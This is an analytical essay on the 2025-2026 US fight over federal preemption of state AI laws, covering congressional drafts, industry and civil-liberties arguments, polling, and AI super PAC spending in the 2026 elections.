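Preemption divides supporters of AI rules in a different way, because it can come packaged with a rule that many of them want. The Senate rejected preemption without such a rule on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Nearly every Republican voted to remove it, but by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to do much the same thing, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

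The president then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Industry groups defend federal preemption of state AI laws mainly with arguments about growth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. So 94% of the benefit depends on the claim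 that state laws slow businesses' adoption of AI. If rules make customers trust AI more, as many supporters of regulation think, the benefit could shrink or become a loss. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

Opponents of preemption make arguments based on fairness and law. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026), Perriello, a former Democratic congressman writing from the campaign trail, compares preemption to the 1994 trade agreement that many workers blame for the loss of factory jobs. The comparison presents preemption as another deal that powerful people make at workers' expense, and readers can follow it without knowing how AI works. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency has the authority to cancel state laws.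 It called the White House plan "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise between the two sides' aims. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

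| Group | Main argument | What it wanted from the law |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA and the White House | Growth and national lead | One light national standard that replaces state laws |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Safety and uniform rules | Federal audits of leading developers, in return for a pause in state law-making |
| Unions and consumer advocates | Fairness | Freedom for states to keep protecting workers and consumers |
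| EPIC | Civil liberties and the limits of federal power | State laws that survive, with stronger safety and testing duties |
| AI safety campaigners | Safety | More action against the dangers of advanced AI |

The draft displeased all of these camps except the one that wrote it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about advanced AI. Audits alone would probably have had wide support, and the freeze on state laws was included to get industry to accept them. Unions worried about surveillance at work stood to lose a lot from the freeze and gain little from audits of four developers.

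Voters appear more open to such a trade than the headline figures suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 16% of respondents, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to stop states from making AI rules at all. Half accepted state rules as a stopgap until there is a federal law, and a further 20% thought states should keep this power permanently. The institute combines the last two groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the half who support state rules only until Congress acts might then accept preemption. Together with the 16%, that makes 66% who might accept a national standard in principle. The question doesn't show how many of them would still accept it if the federal rules were weaker than their state's.

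The second attempt, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. The same two members introduced it in July, and it covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States would have kept their laws on companies and people who use AI, the protection of minors and state purchasing. Unions could still have sought the state laws they cared about, which removed one of their reasons to object.

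On 19 November, 16 days after an election that gave Democrats control of the House from January, Trahan announced a further change, to floor preemption. This sets a federal minimum and lets more protective state laws survive, whereas ceiling preemption bars states from demanding more than federal law does.

A federal floor, which lets states keep stricter laws, satisfies many supporters of state laws but takes away most of what industry would gain. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year to comply with different state rules and federal audits would cost it $4 million. A ceiling that removed all the state costs would leave it $6 million better off, so it might support the bill. Under a floor, it might pay for the federal audits on top of its state costs. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the original version, and it has less reason to join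 now.

People will also dispute which law is "more protective." A state might require a company to publish its safety tests, while federal law requires inspectors to examine them in private. Consumers would learn more under the state law, but inspectors may see more under the federal one. Courts will settle these disputes unless Congress names someone else to do so.

States can also lose their AI rules without an act of Congress. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices to the public. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, but a coalition that defends state laws only at the federal level can still lose them in individual states.

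### What AI companies' money did in the elections

AI investors and companies also fought over preemption through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each group funds candidates from both parties. AI super PACs together spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

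More than a quarter of that went to a single primary, in which Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal election records to show that only 5% of the networks' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's interviewees concluded that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Some of the pattern has a more ordinary explanation, which is that a group seeking allies in the next Congress gets better value from a safe seat, where its candidate is almost certain to win and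 to remember the help.

The results in contested races are weak evidence of whether the advertisements worked. In South Carolina's Senate race, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. If AI had decided the closest races, candidates backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. But most of the Republicans backed by either side lost those races, in a year when Democrats took the House.

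Election results can't be used to separate the effect of an advertisement from the group's reasons for buying it, because the spending wasn't assigned at random. Groups may spend most where their candidate is in trouble, which makes their advertising look ineffective, or where their candidate is already ahead, which makes it look effective. AI groups can also buy advertisements that don't mention AI. Only a randomised test of the advertisements could measure their effect, and neither network appears to have published one.
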